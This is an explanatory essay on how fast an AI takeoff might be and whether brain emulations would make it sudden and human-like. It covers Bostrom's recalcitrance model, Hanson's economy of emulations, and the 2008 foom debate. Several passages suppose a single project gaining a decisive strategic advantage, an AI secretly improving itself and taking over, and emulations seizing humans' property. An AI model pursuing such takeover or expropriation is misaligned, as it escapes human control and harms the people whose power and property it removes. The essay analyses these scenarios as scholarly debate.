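# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and whether brain emulations would make it sudden and human-like

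## What takeoff speed and brain emulation mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People have argued since the 1990s about how long it would last, with guesses ranging from hours to generations. If it took thirty years, a government could pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, but if it took a weekend, the government would have to rely on what it had already prepared. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that institutions in general work too slowly for such a fast takeoff, which would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

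One route to machine intelligence is whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation is called an "upload" or "em" in older texts. Some writers expect emulations to arrive abruptly, and some expect them to be easier to understand and more sympathetic to people than AI designed from scratch.

### How long, how smooth, and who is ahead

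An AI takeoff is the period between a machine reaching general human level and a machine becoming radically superintelligent. Discussions of its speed usually start with the classes in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book's fourth chapter, summarises them: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Takeoff speed is separate from the date of human-level AI, so someone could expect human-level AI in 2090 followed by a takeoff that lasts a week.

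It is easier to compare writers using a two-way split between a fast takeoff, which takes days to months, and a slow one, which takes years to decades. Bostrom's moderate class overlaps both, and other writers draw the line elsewhere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the time the world economy takes to double instead of the calendar.

The duration of a takeoff is easy to confuse with discontinuity, which is a jump well above the earlier trend. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every month for years and continues to do so. In ten months it will grow about a thousandfold, which is very fast but not discontinuous, because the earlier trend would have predicted it. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow overall, as when ability jumps by twenty years' worth of ordinary progress at once and then grows very slowly for decades.

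Real discontinuities seem to be uncommon. In the comments under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post on the same book's treatment of AI and emulation, one contributor held that technology almost always advances fairly smoothly. Others offered exceptions, including nuclear bombs, which were far more powerful than any earlier bomb, and a cipher called Nimbus. Its designer believed that no attack could beat trying all 2^128 possible keys, but an analyst broke it with 256 chosen messages and about 2^10 (roughly a thousand) steps of work. The cipher is a weaker example than it looks, because it was broken less than a year after publication, and the same commenter noted that such collapses are rare among ciphers that have been around for a long time.

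Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether any project gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before anyone else began, but in a thirty-year takeoff the same lead would matter little unless the project could widen it along the way. *Superintelligence 6* cites a review of Bostrom's book in which the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. A person can share that doubt and still expect the world as a whole to change very fast.

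### The intelligence explosion

The argument for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician Good (1965), who imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit this proviso, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

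An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that arises because AI systems (or emulations) do the research that improves them. It is one way a takeoff could happen. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) breaks Good's argument into steps. He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that each stage leads to the next "soon after", barring disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable and notes that some people would say days. The argument implies that AI would become more intelligent, but it doesn't establish which of these timescales is right. It also presumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which different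 systems can be ranked. Chalmers assumes this for simplicity and admits someone might reject it.

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting any cleverer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described a simple version in a 1996 article. In his example, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years. Within that time the speed would pass any finite limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. But the example shows how steady progress per unit of thinking can become runaway progress per calendar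 year, provided the work consists of thinking and does not have to wait for a factory or an experiment.

### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom put the question of speed into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get an improvement out of a given effort. If fifty engineers raise a program's score on a test by 5 points a year, each point takes ten engineer-years, and that figure is the recalcitrance. A hundred engineers facing the same recalcitrance would gain 10 points a year. If the easy fixes have run out by then and each point takes twenty engineer-years, the hundred gain only 5 points a year, the same as the original fifty.

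The ratio is true by definition, so it can't be used to forecast anything without assumptions about how its two parts will change. Bostrom expected effort to grow once a machine reached human level, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine would do the work. He used "crossover" for the point at which the system supplies most of the effort behind its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. For this feedback to speed up progress much, Google's products would have to do nearly everything its employees do.

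Past the crossover, the mathematics changes character. Let I stand for the system's intelligence. With constant effort from outside and constant resistance, I rises in a straight line. If the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to I, constant resistance gives exponential growth. Bostrom also worked through a steeper case, in which resistance falls as intelligence rises. Outside effort is a constant c, and resistance is 1/I, so that

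dI/dt = c · I

and intelligence doubles every 18 months. When the system's own effort has grown to equal c, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

and the next doubling takes about 7.5 months. Eighteen months after the crossover the formula reaches infinity, which means only that one of its assumptions must fail before then.

The speed of takeoff depends on the resistance curve, and Bostrom's book offers little evidence about it. Bostrom expected low resistance partly because a human-level machine might quickly make large gains by reading the whole internet, or because its owners could buy many more computers. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asked why those gains would still be available by then. A machine that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and a project that benefits from cheap hardware would already be using a lot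 of it. The commenter was right at least about reading, since developers trained language models on much of the public web while those models were still far below human ability.

The post lays out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and concludes that it does not hold as stated. Its main doubt is whether a burst of interest would carry a project through the period before the crossover, when people still do most of the work, to the point where the project drives itself. As a rough check, the post compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with measures of progress in the technologies, and finds surprisingly little relation between the two. This was a quick look at a single field, but it counts against assuming that more attention produces proportionally faster progress.

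### Copying a brain

Brain emulation is a way to reach human-level AI without first working out what intelligence is. Chalmers describes it as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Because the match only has to be approximate, the copy must act as the person would but need not reproduce every thought the person would have had.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the method that many people expect to work first. Technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where its neurons lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer simulation of how neurons behave. The procedure destroys the original brain. Chalmers also considers tiny devices that learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time, and a brain scanner precise enough to work from outside the skull, though he did not expect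 such a scanner soon.

Brain emulation requires scanning, models of how neurons work, and computing power. Scanning records the brain's structure, including its connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Biologists have had a connectome for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the 1980s. But a connectome doesn't show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, how strongly, or how the connection changes with use. The neuron models have to supply that information. The computing power needed to run the emulation depends on its level of detail. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that simple neuron models joined by the right connections might be enough, or the simulation might have to track the state of cell membranes and the concentration of chemical messengers. The physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to simulate individual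 molecules, which would make brain emulation infeasible.

What the builders do not need is a theory of thought. Chalmers took software to be the biggest obstacle on the ordinary path to AI, because somebody has to find the right algorithms. An emulator has to know how a neuron responds to its inputs, and can stay ignorant of why billions of them together can do algebra or hold a grudge. (The contrast was sharper in 2014 than it is now. The reading-group post describes the rival route as developing intelligent algorithms by hand, whereas today's developers train large networks whose inner workings they only partly understand.)

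A designer can also borrow a few principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. The result, called neuromorphic AI, might be very unlike a human. Good expected something similar. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that people would build it in their own image.

Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. Takeoff speed does not depend on either question, because an emulation that does a scientist's work speeds up science either way.

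### Two meanings of "sudden", three of "human-like"

Calling emulation sudden may mean that it would arrive abruptly. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to theft. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby, people could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, and then get all of it in an afternoon. The brain is similarly a finished technology, and emulators would be stealing its design. Whether emulation would actually arrive all at once depends on which of the three inputs comes last.

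"Sudden" may also describe what happens after the first emulation exists. Bostrom expected improvement to become easier at that point, since programmers could adjust the copy's software and would no longer need halls of scanning machines. They could also run more copies, or faster ones, if there is a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power already in place than the first copy uses. He expected the easy gains to run out eventually, and thought that regulation might slow things further. Either kind of suddenness could occur without the other. The first emulation might surprise everybody but take up the world's largest supercomputer while thinking at a tenth of human speed, in which case little would change for years. Or researchers might progress publicly from insects to mice to monkeys, surprising nobody, and the number of human copies might then double every month.

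"Human-like" can mean predictable to us, well disposed to us, or likely to stay that way. People have long experience of what human minds find hard, how they make mistakes and when they tire, and much of that knowledge would apply to a faithful copy. Predictability doesn't imply goodwill, since people can predict some of their enemies. A faithful copy of a kind and steady person might be both predictable and well disposed at first, but its owners could then edit it, run it a thousand times faster than the people it used to know, or copy it ten thousand times and keep only the copies that worked hardest. Early emulations might also be poor copies. The reading-group post allows for copies that resemble humans in general but no one in particular, and for copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects.

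## Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulations, 1994 to 2016

Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, but he expected the world as a whole to change abruptly once someone could copy a brain. He gave his reasons in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay he wrote after nine years in AI research. His forecast assumes that factories could make workers, but not that any machine would be smarter than a person.

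### Porting a program nobody understands

Hanson began with the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks ever attempted. Computers would keep improving, so engineers might have hardware as powerful as a brain long before anyone knew how to program it to think. Machines would beat people at many specific jobs, but most production would still need a human mind. Anything that could replace human labour would therefore be extremely valuable.

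Copying a brain would avoid the design problem. Programmers can move, or "port", an old program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Hanson expected a model of these parts to tolerate small errors because real brains do.

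The economist Arnold Kling (2008) thought this impossible. He argued that a brain depends on everything its body has been through, so an emulator that had never lived in his body could not direct it to catch a baseball. A commenter replied that the copied patterns had lived in Kling's body, so the skill would be copied too. That answers Kling if the scan records whatever changed in his brain as he learned to catch.

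### Why the transition would be sharp

Hanson expected emulations to be of little use until they were good enough to stay sane. A copy with no senses would probably go mad, and so would one with a small but important fault, for instance in how hormones regulate its emotions. But a sane copy could write novels or do mathematics with only crude eyes and fingers, and investors would pay to make more. Hanson called the start of this investment a "sharp transition", and it is the "dawn" in his essay's subtitle.

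The transition is sharp because it depends on when emulations become profitable. While an emulation costs more than it earns, nobody has a commercial reason to fund a second. Once it earns more than it costs, investors have a reason to fund not just a second copy but a thousandth. Copies need no childhood or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories can build computers and lenders can finance them.

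Much of this depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Hanson assumed that fast hardware would already exist when the models of neurons were ready, a situation also known as a hardware overhang. He thought that delaying emulation would make its arrival more sudden, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held back the last technology it needed. He thought delay would also make the outcome less fair. The first few emulations could run so fast, and gain so much experience before others joined them, that billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly all the jobs.

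Hanson did allow for a slow start after the first emulations. People learn most jobs by working with others, and at first most of an emulation's coworkers would be humans working at normal speed. Janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early emulations would have poor bodies or none.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson explained the effect on wages with the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. When somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its income would cover some minimum standard. She might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its own brain and body.

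Hanson gave no figures, so suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A copy of an emulated lawyer needs $15,000 a year for electricity, computer time and whatever else makes its life tolerable, and $5,000 a year to repay the loan, so it comes out ahead at any wage above $20,000. The emulated lawyer therefore keeps agreeing to new copies, which compete for the same work and push the wage down until it reaches $20,000. If a second emulated lawyer would accept $12,000, including loan repayments, copies of that lawyer push the wage down to $12,000 and become a large share of all contract lawyers.

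Wages would fall even if most emulations refused to take part. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing people, but enough that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up. Their copies can also learn other trades, so wages would fall too, though more slowly, in professions where nobody has volunteered for a scan.

Total wealth can rise while wages fall. If 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each, their total income is $100 million. If there are instead 20,000 copies earning $20,000 each, the total is $400 million, because the number of workers has grown by a factor of twenty while the wage has fallen by a factor of five. If the number of workers had only tripled, the total would have dropped to $60 million. Hanson expected the number of workers across the whole economy to grow by a larger factor than wages fell, as he told a questioner after his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated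 Minds* (2012). Land and company shares would also gain value, because there would be far more workers to use them.

An ordinary person who owned a mix of shares, land and loans to emulations could stop working and get richer. Someone with only their labor to sell would be ruined, unless a government taxed the copies and passed on the money. Hanson preferred such a tax to a ban, but he admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains, so his claim that almost everyone could be better off is only about what is possible.

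### Selection among copies

Cheap copying would also change which kinds of people are common. Human values evolve slowly because a generation takes decades and children pick up much of their outlook from people other than their parents. A copy starts with all of its original's values and can make a copy of its own the same day. If one emulation in a million were willing to be copied, and its line doubled every month while the rest stayed as they were, that line would be about as numerous as all the others together after twenty months, since 2^20 is a little over a million.

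Hanson expected selection to eventually favor emulations whose values brought their line the highest long-run return, whether they spent on copies, on training or on rest. Emulations that made copies for the pleasure of the company would multiply at first and then run short of money. The eventual winners would take low wages and still value being alive. They would also mind their own end less than most people do, and regard the loss of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a party because they had been too drunk. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking them out, because they would be the most likely to repay. Selection would work against the desire for children, because an adult copy is cheaper and can start work at once.

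Even if every copy were perfectly faithful, the population would still drift away from ordinary humanity, because the copies would come from unusual originals. Hanson expected this drift to be "very fast indeed". He hoped human values were varied enough for employers to find what they wanted without drugs or torture, though he thought someone would probably use such methods if they worked.

### Two jumps in the growth rate

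Hanson used economic history to get a numerical estimate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided the human past into eras, each with its own fairly steady growth rate. He used population as a stand-in for output in the earliest era.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
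| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson wrote that if another jump of similar size came next, the world economy would double in a week to a month. His own figures give somewhat longer times, from about three weeks to three months. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about 22 days, and divided by 60 it is 3 months. *Phase Shifts*, a blogger's summary of Hanson's work, suggests where the shorter times came from. Hanson had also argued that industrial growth was still speeding up and would settle at a doubling every six years or so. Six years divided by 250 is about nine days, and divided by 60 it is about five weeks. Those times are very close to his range of a week to a month.

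The slip matters less than the small sample, since two jumps give only two ratios. Even if the next ratio were a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier two, it would be equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three, so it would have only a one in three chance of falling between 60 and 250. Two ratios also can't establish that there will be another jump. Hanson suggested a further transition, from the era of growing animal brains to the era of human hunters, but called it very speculative. Including it would also put brain size and economic output in one series, with no obvious reason why they should follow the same rule. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* describes the size of the next jump as a guess.

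Even the number of past transitions depends on the curve a researcher fits. The economist Thomas Philippon found that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. He found that the size of these amounts changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If his model is extended forward, growth rates fall towards zero. Productivity is not the same as total output, so this does not refute Hanson, but it shows that another reasonable reading of the past contains no sixty-fold jump that could recur.

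Hanson was usually careful about the strength of this evidence. In the abstract of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time measured in days. The 2008 article opened by firmly predicting a break "more dramatic" than farming or industry, but Hanson complained on his blog that his last draft had said only that such a break "may follow" and might be "just as dramatic". He later allowed more time as well. In a restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the transition to come within the next few centuries and take roughly a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

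Hanson's argument about labour was better than his argument from the pattern. Today a firm can buy machines quickly, but the economy can't produce skilled adults quickly, and a thousand machines are little use to a person who can only work one. If factories made the workers too, that limit would disappear. Computing costs also fall faster than the economy grows, so workers made of computers would get steadily cheaper, and using computers more heavily would make them improve faster. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models usually do predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. More capital produces more output, which buys more capital, and a shortage of people no longer slows the process. These models explain why growth might accelerate greatly, but they don't show that the economy would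 double in a month in particular.

### What The Age of Em added

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes cheap emulations and works out what society would follow. Throughout the book, he assumes that the economy doubles every month. He based this partly on 3D printers that could print half of their own components in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in 33 days.

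Speed is the main difference between Hanson's emulations and people. He assumed that the cost of running a mind would rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. In the 2012 talk he described a firm that replaces its top 21 managers with one manager running 21 times as fast, who has fewer meetings to attend. Where emulations live also depends on their speed. Two people at human speed can talk across the planet without noticing the delay, but Hanson estimated that minds 16 times faster could do so only within about 1,000 kilometres, and minds 16 million times faster only within one metre. The fastest would therefore crowd into the centres of a few dense cities.

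The transition could seem sudden to humans but slow to emulations. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, a month would feel like about 83 years, so an economy that doubled every month would seem to grow more slowly than today's economy does to us. Hanson thought the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, or a millennium or two for emulations running at that speed. If output doubled every month, it would grow nearly 17 million times larger in two years.

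Most of the trillions of emulations would descend from a few hundred people, with all the copies of one person forming a clan. Hanson expected clans to borrow money, take part in politics and be legally responsible for their members' conduct. A clan can do all this without being a superorganism, whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. Because copies would start and end so often, employers might copy whole teams together so that friends and lovers stayed together. In one of his examples, a plumber makes a thousand copies every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of very light work, although his copies worked a total of 2,000 hours that day.

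Hanson's emulated workers fall in love, argue and gossip. They stay human because he limited his forecast to an early period in which nobody can merge two minds or extract the useful part of one, though he allowed small adjustments such as reducing the sex drive. The forecast therefore depends on the same ignorance of how minds work that made porting attractive in 1994, and the emulations may not stay human once that ignorance ends.

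Biological humans would earn almost nothing from work but might become very rich from investments. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. Hanson hoped that emulations would leave this property alone, just as workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, because an attack on one group's property would endanger everyone's.

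### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepted emulations for the sake of argument but rejected most of what Hanson drew from them. In ten objections on Econlib (2016), he called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning laws alone could prevent it, and that other obstacles included scarce resources, hostile governments and any task that emulations do badly and slow humans must do for them. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replied that a sceptic could have used the same argument against farming and industry, and that people overcame the bottlenecks both times. In a second Econlib post, Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

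If the steps behind a fifteen-year doubling of the economy have to happen one after another, and emulations make 95% of them instantaneous, the remaining 5% would still take nine months. For the economy to double every month, the slow steps could make up no more than 1 part in 180 of the original time. That is a demanding condition, and a printer that copies itself in 33 days doesn't show that mines, power stations and courts could meet it. But Caplan's position is demanding too. For the growth rate not even to double, bottlenecks would have to hold up about half of the process, despite trillions of skilled workers looking for ways round them. Past transitions don't settle the matter, since farmers had millennia to clear their obstacles and industrialists had centuries.

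Caplan also thought the emulated workers would be much less human than Hanson supposed. He argued that employers who could copy anyone should choose "humble workaholics" with hardly any private life, and that the law would let employers own the copies because few people would regard them as human. Hanson answered that docility and slavery are not especially productive today, and that nobody motivates the few hundred most productive people in the world with threats of pain. Caplan replied that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, built a bomb quickly because they feared execution.

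Caplan and Hanson then tried to measure how much of the book depended on this. Caplan audited five randomly chosen pages and found them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted only 63% from the details Caplan gave, and traced half of those errors to the assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment for their copies or be killed against their will. This argument is stronger for the first emulations than for the ten-thousandth copy of one. Hanson's appeal to the history of slavery is weaker. No slave owner could restore a slave from a backup, and *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) disputes several of his statements about that history.

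Caplan's last objection was that emulations might seize the rich retirees' property. Emulations would experience millennia in a single human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance over a hundred generations would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what happened after the first year or two. His reply does not refute the calculation, but the result depends on the 0.5%, which Caplan chose for illustration. Caplan thought that docile emulations would pose no serious threat, so the two dangers he described are unlikely to occur together.

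### Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander admired the book but worried about those small adjustments. In *Book Review* (2016), he wrote that doctors can already reduce sexual desire or sharpen attention with drugs, and that the main restraints are side effects in the body, the danger of experimenting on living brains, and the law. An emulation has no body to harm and can be restored from a saved copy, so researchers could run trials on thousands of identical subjects. Alexander expected that employers would eventually give workers permanent artificial concentration and control their sense of reward, and that these workers would not fall in love.

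Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. Even well-motivated workers get more done when they take breaks. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities outside the current task, and love and friendship help people form alliances. An employer who removed these traits might get a worse worker. Hanson pointed to Alexander himself, who held a demanding job and also wrote long essays, as the sort of person an emulation economy would want to copy unaltered. This is a good argument against crude editing in the early years, but it is weaker over a subjective millennium because it applies only to profitable traits. A commenter also noted that an edit saving 10% of the computing cost could let one altered emulation and its copies take over an industry.

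Alexander also doubted that emulations would come first. Surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than 50 years away, whereas Hanson put emulation about a century away. Hanson preferred what experts had told him informally, that their own fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander complained that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists the same question, and that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology. For example, the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. In 2016, researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm. Hanson replied only that he claimed less expertise on how likely his scenario was. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation.

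Hanson dismissed outright the possibility that a single AI might improve itself in secret and then take over, comparing it to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. Alexander thought this no stranger than a civilisation passing from humans to emulations in a year or two. Hanson had already argued about such runaway leads in 2008, including in "Emulations Go Foom", in which a project that copies brains pulls ahead.

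## The 2008 debate over whether one emulation project could pull ahead

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called going "foom". James Miller, an economist, and Carl Shulman, who later wrote a paper on emulations, contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Most of the debate was about AI designed from scratch, but for three days in November it turned to emulations.

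All four assumed that cheap emulations would transform the economy. They disagreed about whether the first project to make them could get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

### A race with many entrants

Hanson's scenario in *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) starts with investors seeking exclusive rights to an emulation that undercuts most wages, which would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson thought an attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but that nobody with a trillion dollars to spend would believe the people asking for it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. If the prize were $10 trillion, a 1% chance would be worth $100 billion, a hundred times a $1 billion stake.

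Most of these groups would fail within ten years, because investors rarely put up with losses for longer than that. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he expected that rivals could copy the successful approach without starting over. He also expected the news to bring them plenty of money. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

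The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper by simplifying the simulation and checking that the copy stayed sane. Hanson expected the cost to fall quickly by several factors of ten and then much more slowly, and he expected most of the savings to come from many small improvements. A project might keep one great insight to itself, but it would have more trouble finding thousands of small ones alone or keeping them secret.

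Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an inventor who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software, because good tools also need many small refinements from a large community of builders and users.

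Hanson thought sales would spread the gains further. Some project would start selling its emulations as soon as they cost much less than the wages of some profession, even if this helped rivals learn how they worked. Regulators might take months or years to approve them, and customers would have to reorganise their work. Fast emulations would then improve computer chips and emulation software, and the whole economy would speed up until it settled at a new growth rate, as it had after farming and industry began. The leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not expect it to take over.

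Hanson attributed the largest leads in history to the difficulty of copying the leader. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because an improvement to the human brain could spread only to human descendants. Farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could watch and imitate them, so their leads were much smaller. Emulation projects would share a hiring pool and suppliers, so he expected their secrets to leak too.

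### Engineers who copy themselves

In Hanson's story, the leading project sells emulations once they cost less than human workers. Shulman (2008) replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that by then it is also cheaper for the project to run copies of its own engineers than to hire anyone else. The copies already know the design. They can run at high speed to learn whatever they lack, and the project can then duplicate them. From then on, the limit on research is computing hardware rather than the number of experts.

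A billion-dollar project might have employed a few thousand people of mixed ability. Shulman thought that with a large share of a country's server farms, the project could immediately run many millions of copies of its best people. If a few thousand people had been making substantial progress, millions should make emulations several times more efficient, even if discoveries were getting harder. The same computers could then run several times as many researchers.

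He expressed this in a small model. Let s be the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent on emulation design. Let h be the amount of hardware, and let e be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has h × e researchers, each of whom adds one researcher-year of knowledge a year:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Efficiency, e(s), depends on what the project has learned. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run but did not specify the form of e(s), and one commenter asked for someone to explain the idea with equations.

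A simple choice is to make e proportional to s^r. Here r, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research effort lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. If r is 0.5, they can run only about 1.4 times as many, and if r is 1.5, about 2.8 times as many.

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers. At r = 1, its knowledge grows 10% a year and doubles every 6.9 years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* later used the same exponential growth as its starting point for modelling AI. At r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7, because the number of researchers grows more slowly than the knowledge they have to double. At r = 1.5, the doublings take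 5.9 years, then 4.1, then 2.9, and the formula gives infinite knowledge after 20 years.

With a thousand times as much hardware, the project could start with a million researchers, and these times would all be 1,000 times shorter. The steady doubling would take two and a half days instead of 6.9 years, and the formula for r = 1.5 would diverge in about a week. The table also shows how long the project would take to make its emulations a thousand times more efficient. That is one reading of the "several orders of magnitude" that Hanson expected to come easily.

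| r | First two doublings of knowledge, starting with 1,000 researchers | Thousandfold efficiency, starting with 1,000 researchers | Thousandfold efficiency, starting with 1,000,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 and 11.7 years | about 20,000 years | about 20 years |
| 1 | 6.9 and 6.9 years | 69 years | 25 days |
| 1.5 | 5.9 and 4.1 years | 18 years | just under 7 days |

In this version of the model, h sets the pace and r determines whether growth accelerates. Shulman gave h a larger role, writing that steady doubling requires a very specific e(s), which differs for each value of h. In his view, much less hardware would slow improvement to a crawl, and ten times more would make it "an immediate explosion". But if e is proportional to s^r, knowledge doubles steadily whenever r is 1, however much hardware there is. Ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time from 6.9 years to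 about eight months, but each later doubling also takes about eight months.

Shulman's statement is correct if he meant doubling at one particular rate, such as once a year, since e(s) would then have to match h. It is also correct if knowledge goes out of date. Suppose r is 1 and 5% of the stock becomes useless every year. If a thousand researchers add 10% a year, the stock grows, but 400 would add only 4%, and it would shrink. A project would then need a minimum amount of hardware to get started.

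Shulman's practical conclusion depends on r more than his post suggests. At r = 1, a project with a million researchers could get its thousandfold improvement in 25 days, well within the one-year lead that Hanson allowed. At r = 0.5 it would need 20 years, giving its rivals time to catch up. Hanson's own forecast of easy savings followed by hard ones amounts to an r that starts high and later falls. This counts against his side of the argument, because the easy savings would come when the leader was alone. None of the debaters estimated r, though researchers have since tried to measure it for AI software.

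The model also favors the leader. It treats a million people working for one year as equal to a thousand people working for a thousand years, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Copies of the same few engineers might miss the same things, and testing whether an altered emulation stays sane would use some of the hardware. So the true times would be longer than those in the table, perhaps much longer.

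### Renting the copies or keeping them

Hanson said that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". Making emulations cheaply would earn the leader money, he argued, but anyone with money can pay for research, so the leader would have no special advantage in making emulations cheaper still. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers wholesale while its rivals paid retail, and that this advantage would compound.

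Hanson replied that using its own emulations would carry an opportunity cost for the project, which is the income it gives up by not selling them or renting them out. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and could earn $100,000 a year. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it pays $20,000 and gives up $80,000 in profit, for a total of $100,000, the same amount a rival would pay to hire one. Hanson also argued that if supplying yourself were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to get it, but conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up.

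This argument works while hardware is scarce, because every copy the project keeps is then one fewer that it can rent out. But if the project can get more computers, it can rent out as many engineers as the market will take at a good price and still run others for itself. Hanson's 1994 forecast implies that extra copies would push wages down, so renting out one more engineer would bring in little more than the cost of running it.

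Shulman pointed out that a project that sold its technology would soon have competitors, because rights over ideas are not secure. Waiting could also make the technology much more valuable. Yudkowsky suggested that the project could instead do what many information companies already do, which is to keep the program private and sell only what it produces. Shulman had described a similar plan, in which fast emulations could write novels, music and computer games, and the project could sell them through a website without saying who had made them.

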